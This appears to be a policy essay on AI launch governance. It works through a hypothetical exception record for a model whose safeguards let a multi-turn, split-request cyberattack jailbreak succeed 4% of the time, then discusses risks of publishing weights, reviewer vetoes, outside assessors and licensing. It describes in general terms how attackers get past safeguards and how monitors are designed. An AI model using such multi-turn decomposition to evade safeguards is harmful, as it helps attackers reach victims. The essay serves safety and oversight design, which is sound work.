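A hypothetical developer plans to offer a new model through its own servers on 1 March 2027. Its launch bar requires the safeguards to stop at least 99% of experts' attempts to get help with a cyberattack in each of six tests. The model meets every requirement except in the sixth test, where experts spread a forbidden request across a long conversation of harmless-looking questions. In that test, 20 of 500 attempts succeed.

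That is a 4% failure rate. With 500 attempts, the true rate is probably between 2.6% and 6.1%, so the team can't attribute the result to chance. The repair, a new monitor that reads whole conversations instead of single messages, will take seven weeks.

A 4% failure rate is riskier than it may sound because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 17 attempts. Suspending an account after three blocked attempts cuts the chance to about 11.5% per account. But someone who opens six accounts has a 52% chance, so suspensions help only if the developer knows who its customers are.

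The developer could therefore grant an exception on these terms.

| Field | Entry for the hosted model | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Safeguards stop at least 99% of expert attempts in every cyberattack test | Still shows which requirement the model missed |
| Scope | 200 organisations with verified identities; nobody may retrain the model | No force: anyone can copy and retrain it |
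| Reason | The new monitor takes seven weeks, and defenders want the model now | Weaker: the monitor won't protect the copies |
| Risk | In long conversations, 4% of expert attempts got help with a cyberattack. Most victims wouldn't be customers | Too low, because users can remove the safeguards |
| Compensating control | The system suspends an account after three blocked attempts. Staff review flagged conversations within an hour. Last outside test: 24 February | No force: the developer can't see the conversations |
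| Withdrawal trigger | The engineer on duty cuts off access if someone publishes a working method, if a customer's account is involved in a real attack, or if more than 16 of the week's 200 planted attacks succeed | No force: there is nothing to cut off |
| Risk owner | Martin Hale, head of the model business | Still names someone, who can no longer limit the harm |
| Approver | Joanna Reid, chief executive, 26 February, with the consent of the board's safety committee | Still shows who decided |
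| Dissent | Samir Aziz, safety reviewer, expects someone to find a repeatable method by 29 March | Useful for judging the next launch, but too late for this one |
| Repair plan | New monitor live by 19 April; three named engineers | Protects only the hosted version |
| Expiry date | 26 April. Access ends that day unless Reid and the committee approve an extension | No force |

The limit in the withdrawal trigger should allow for chance variation. If the failure rate stays at 4%, about 8 of the 200 planted attacks will succeed in a typical week. A limit of 10 would often cause a withdrawal by chance, and staff would soon learn to ignore the trigger. More than 16 successes would occur by chance in fewer than one week in a hundred, so a count that high probably means something has changed.

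The trigger also covers published methods, because the attempts aren't independent. A method that works once will probably work again, and one person can share it with thousands. The engineer on duty must be able to cut off access without asking Hale, who would lose sales.

Withdrawing a model is easier than withdrawing most software in one respect, because customers can often go back to the previous model if the developer keeps it running. But withdrawal doesn't undo an attack that has already happened, and it becomes harder as more customers rely on the new model. This is a good reason to keep the limit of 200 organisations until the repair is finished.

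OpenAI's legal framework includes conditions similar to the reopening conditions. OpenAI will update its report on a model covered by EU rules if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the case for accepting the risks has been seriously undermined, for example by a serious incident. It also checks every six months whether its most capable models need an updated report. Six months is a reasonable interval for a model that met every requirement, but an eight-week exception would expire long before the first check.

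Some failed tests shouldn't qualify for an exception. If the sixth test had concerned biological weapons, a single successful attempt could have contributed to an irreversible disaster, and suspending accounts or cutting off access afterwards would have done little to help. The developer should list such tests when it sets the launch criteria, because once a test has failed, the team will have good arguments for an exception.

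### When the developer publishes the weights

Once a model's weights are published, the scope, compensating control, withdrawal trigger and expiry date have no effect. Those are four of the record's eleven fields. Most of the others only show who decided and what they knew, which may help a court or the next reviewer but can't protect anyone from this model.

Publishing a model's weights also changes the arithmetic, because the risk has no end date. In the document-sharing example, a fix would end the risk, and the length of the fix mattered little because a longer one raised both the risk of shipping and the cost of waiting. If the weekly chance of a serious attack is 0.1%, an eight-week exception for a hosted model carries a risk of about 0.8%, while published weights carry a risk of 23% over five years. The weekly chance would probably also be higher for published weights, because the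 developer can't suspend an account or block an answer.

A delay therefore helps only if something improves in the meantime. For example, the developer might remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself, or software makers might fix the flaws that the model can find. Waiting seven weeks for a monitor that runs only on the developer's servers would not help.

OpenAI recognises part of this difference. Under its Preparedness Framework, publishing the weights of an existing model can require a new review, and testers should consider retraining the model to see what others could make it do. One of the framework's example safeguards, filtering dangerous material out of the training data, can still have some effect after publication. Many of the others, such as blocking answers, banning accounts and checking identities, depend on the developer controlling access. Only safeguards that survive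 a determined attempt to remove them should count towards the bar for published weights.

The benefits of publishing the weights are just as permanent. Researchers can study the model in detail, companies can run it without sending their data to anyone, and no developer can take it away or raise the price. The extra risk may also shrink once others have published more capable models. For most models, the benefits probably outweigh the risk. But a developer that is unsure can offer a hosted version first and publish the weights six months later, whereas it can't take back weights it has already published.

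### What would make an AI veto credible

OpenAI has already given some people a veto over training runs. Its September 2026 guidelines call for a documented safety case before a large reinforcement learning run starts or continues. According to 卜's Chinese news report on the guidelines, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the senior reviewers include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can stop the run. Under the Preparedness Framework, none of these three can veto a launch.

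Training vetoes are useful because stopping a run is less disruptive than withdrawing a model that customers rely on. But all three reviewers are executives of the company that wants the model. Several things would make it easier to trust that such a veto would hold.

The developer could publish the bar in advance, so that a reviewer who refuses a launch can point to a requirement everyone has seen. One objection is that teams will train their models to pass the published tests. The developer can prevent most of this by publishing the type of test and the required result but not the questions. A harder objection is that a developer facing legal penalties for breaking its own rules will set an easy bar. Publication at least lets outsiders notice this and compare the bar with those of rivals.

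Dissent should also go on the record. 卜 reports that, under the guidelines, someone who did not write the safety case writes a dissent report looking for holes in it, and the training team must respond. Because the report is required every time, writing it doesn't look disloyal. But a compulsory objection can become a formality, leaving executives unable to tell a serious warning from an exercise. The dissent writer should therefore have to state whether they would approve the run.

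Written dissent can leak, lawyers can use it against the company after an accident, and attackers could use it to find a weak safeguard. A developer could deal with the last problem by giving the full report to the board and outside assessors, then publishing a summary a few months later without the exploitable details. The developer can't remove the legal risk, but an executive who overrules a written warning should probably face some.

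Reviewers need protection as well. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter written after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the company was still developing its internal policies while they worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They argue that employees have to guess where the line is if conduct that was normal one month is grounds for dismissal the next. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Either way, a developer can lower the risk by writing down which outside organisations a reviewer may talk to, what they may share and whom to ask when unsure.

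Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, presents the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps AI whistleblowers, and the facts are in dispute, so the case is weak evidence about how OpenAI treats objections. But it illustrates a problem for any developer, because colleagues can't tell from outside whether a reviewer was fired for a leak or for an objection.

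One remedy is to require an independent director's approval before the company dismisses anyone who has objected to a launch in the past year. The company could still suspend the person's access immediately and keep paying them while the director reviewed the case, which would cost very little for a handful of reviewers. This would help address the concerns companies will raise about protecting secrets and about poor employees filing objections to keep their jobs.

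The most effective change would be to let an outside party delay a launch. OpenAI's embedded assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce) don't have that power. The company's protocols for their work cover matters such as scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

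A dispute over access followed within weeks. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo was to have six evaluators inside OpenAI for four months. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

An assessor that can only ask for access has little leverage. If it could delay a launch until it had seen enough evidence, the developer would have a reason to provide that evidence quickly. ProPublica's account of the FedRAMP review suggests the same, since Microsoft had little reason to hurry while its customers could use the product.

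The power should have limits. An outside assessor might be allowed to hold a launch once, for up to 14 days, by giving written reasons. The board would then have to decide and publish its answer. Two weeks is too short to fix a serious flaw, but it would give the board time to hear about the dispute, and launching afterward without a good reply would be embarrassing.

The main objections are these:

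- The delay costs money. If a new model raised the sales of a company with $40 billion in annual revenue by 5%, holding it for 14 days would cost about $77 million in sales. The developer can avoid most of this by bringing the assessor in when its own safety reviewers start, so that the two reviews overlap.
- More people will know the company's secrets. Assessors can work on the developer's premises, as OpenAI's do, and accept limits on working for rivals afterwards. This reduces the risk of leaks but doesn't eliminate it.
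- The assessor may become too friendly, particularly if the developer pays it and can choose another next year. A fund that several developers pay into, with someone else choosing the assessor, would be better.
- Rivals won't wait. Two weeks is a small handicap, but a developer that keeps finding reasons to wait could lose customers and staff to a less careful one.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan under which all leading developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing agreed limits on capability. OpenAI argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to rivals. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify where the limit should be or how a developer would pass the check.

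Under shared rules, delaying a launch would put a developer at much less of a disadvantage, because nobody would gain by refusing to wait. But each developer would need to trust that the others were following the rules, and they are unlikely to trust one another's assurances, so shared rules increase the need for an outside assessor.

### Licensing, as in aviation and nuclear power

Some people think the software gate is the wrong model for frontier AI. Software companies accept that they will ship some flaws and fix them later, which is tolerable when the typical loss is a few hundred thousand dollars. In aviation and nuclear power, an operator has to satisfy a regulator before it begins operating, and the official who decides gains nothing from an early start.

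David Robinson made this argument when he left OpenAI. He had led transparency work on its safety team (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026) and says he led the writing of its launch safety reports. He wrote that OpenAI has thrived by trial and error, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants model releases to have "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

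Licensing would fix the parts of the software gate that work worst for AI. A regulator representing the public would decide whether to accept the risk, and could refuse without worrying about a bonus or a rival. The developer would have to prove its case before starting. The regulator could also require a licence for training, which would cover the period when the Hugging Face break-in happened.

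The strongest reply is that licensing depends on knowledge nobody has about AI. Engineers can calculate when a wing will break, and regulators can learn from millions of flights. No comparable theory predicts what a larger model will be able to do. A regulator asked to license one would have to use the same uncertain tests as the developer, probably with fewer experts. It might then approve or refuse everything, without being able to defend either choice.

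A nuclear plant may run for 40 years, so a three-year review takes up little of its life, but a year-long review of an AI model could last until the model was obsolete. Strict licensing in one country might also move development to another, and large companies could cope with the paperwork more easily than small ones.

A licence doesn't guarantee independence, either. The US aviation regulator had delegated much of the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two crashes killed 346 people. An AI regulator short of experts would be tempted to do the same.

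Supporters of licensing can answer that not knowing whether a model is safe is a reason for more caution and a poor reason to let the company selling it decide. Licensing the developer instead of each model could also avoid some of the delay, much as an airline holds an operating certificate and doesn't ask permission for every flight. The regulator would inspect the developer's tests, monitoring and exception register, and could suspend the licence if they were poor.

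Launch gates and licensing suit different decisions. A developer that updates a hosted model every few weeks, and can restore the old version within a day, is in much the same position as an online software service. Waiting for a regulator each time would delay updates considerably and prevent few serious accidents. Publishing the weights of a model that can attack well-protected systems without human help is more like starting a reactor that nobody can shut down, because the copies can't be recalled. Such releases would be rare, and a wait of several months would be short compared with how long the copies will exist. If only that step required a licence, the ordinary launch gate would still cover nearly every other decision.
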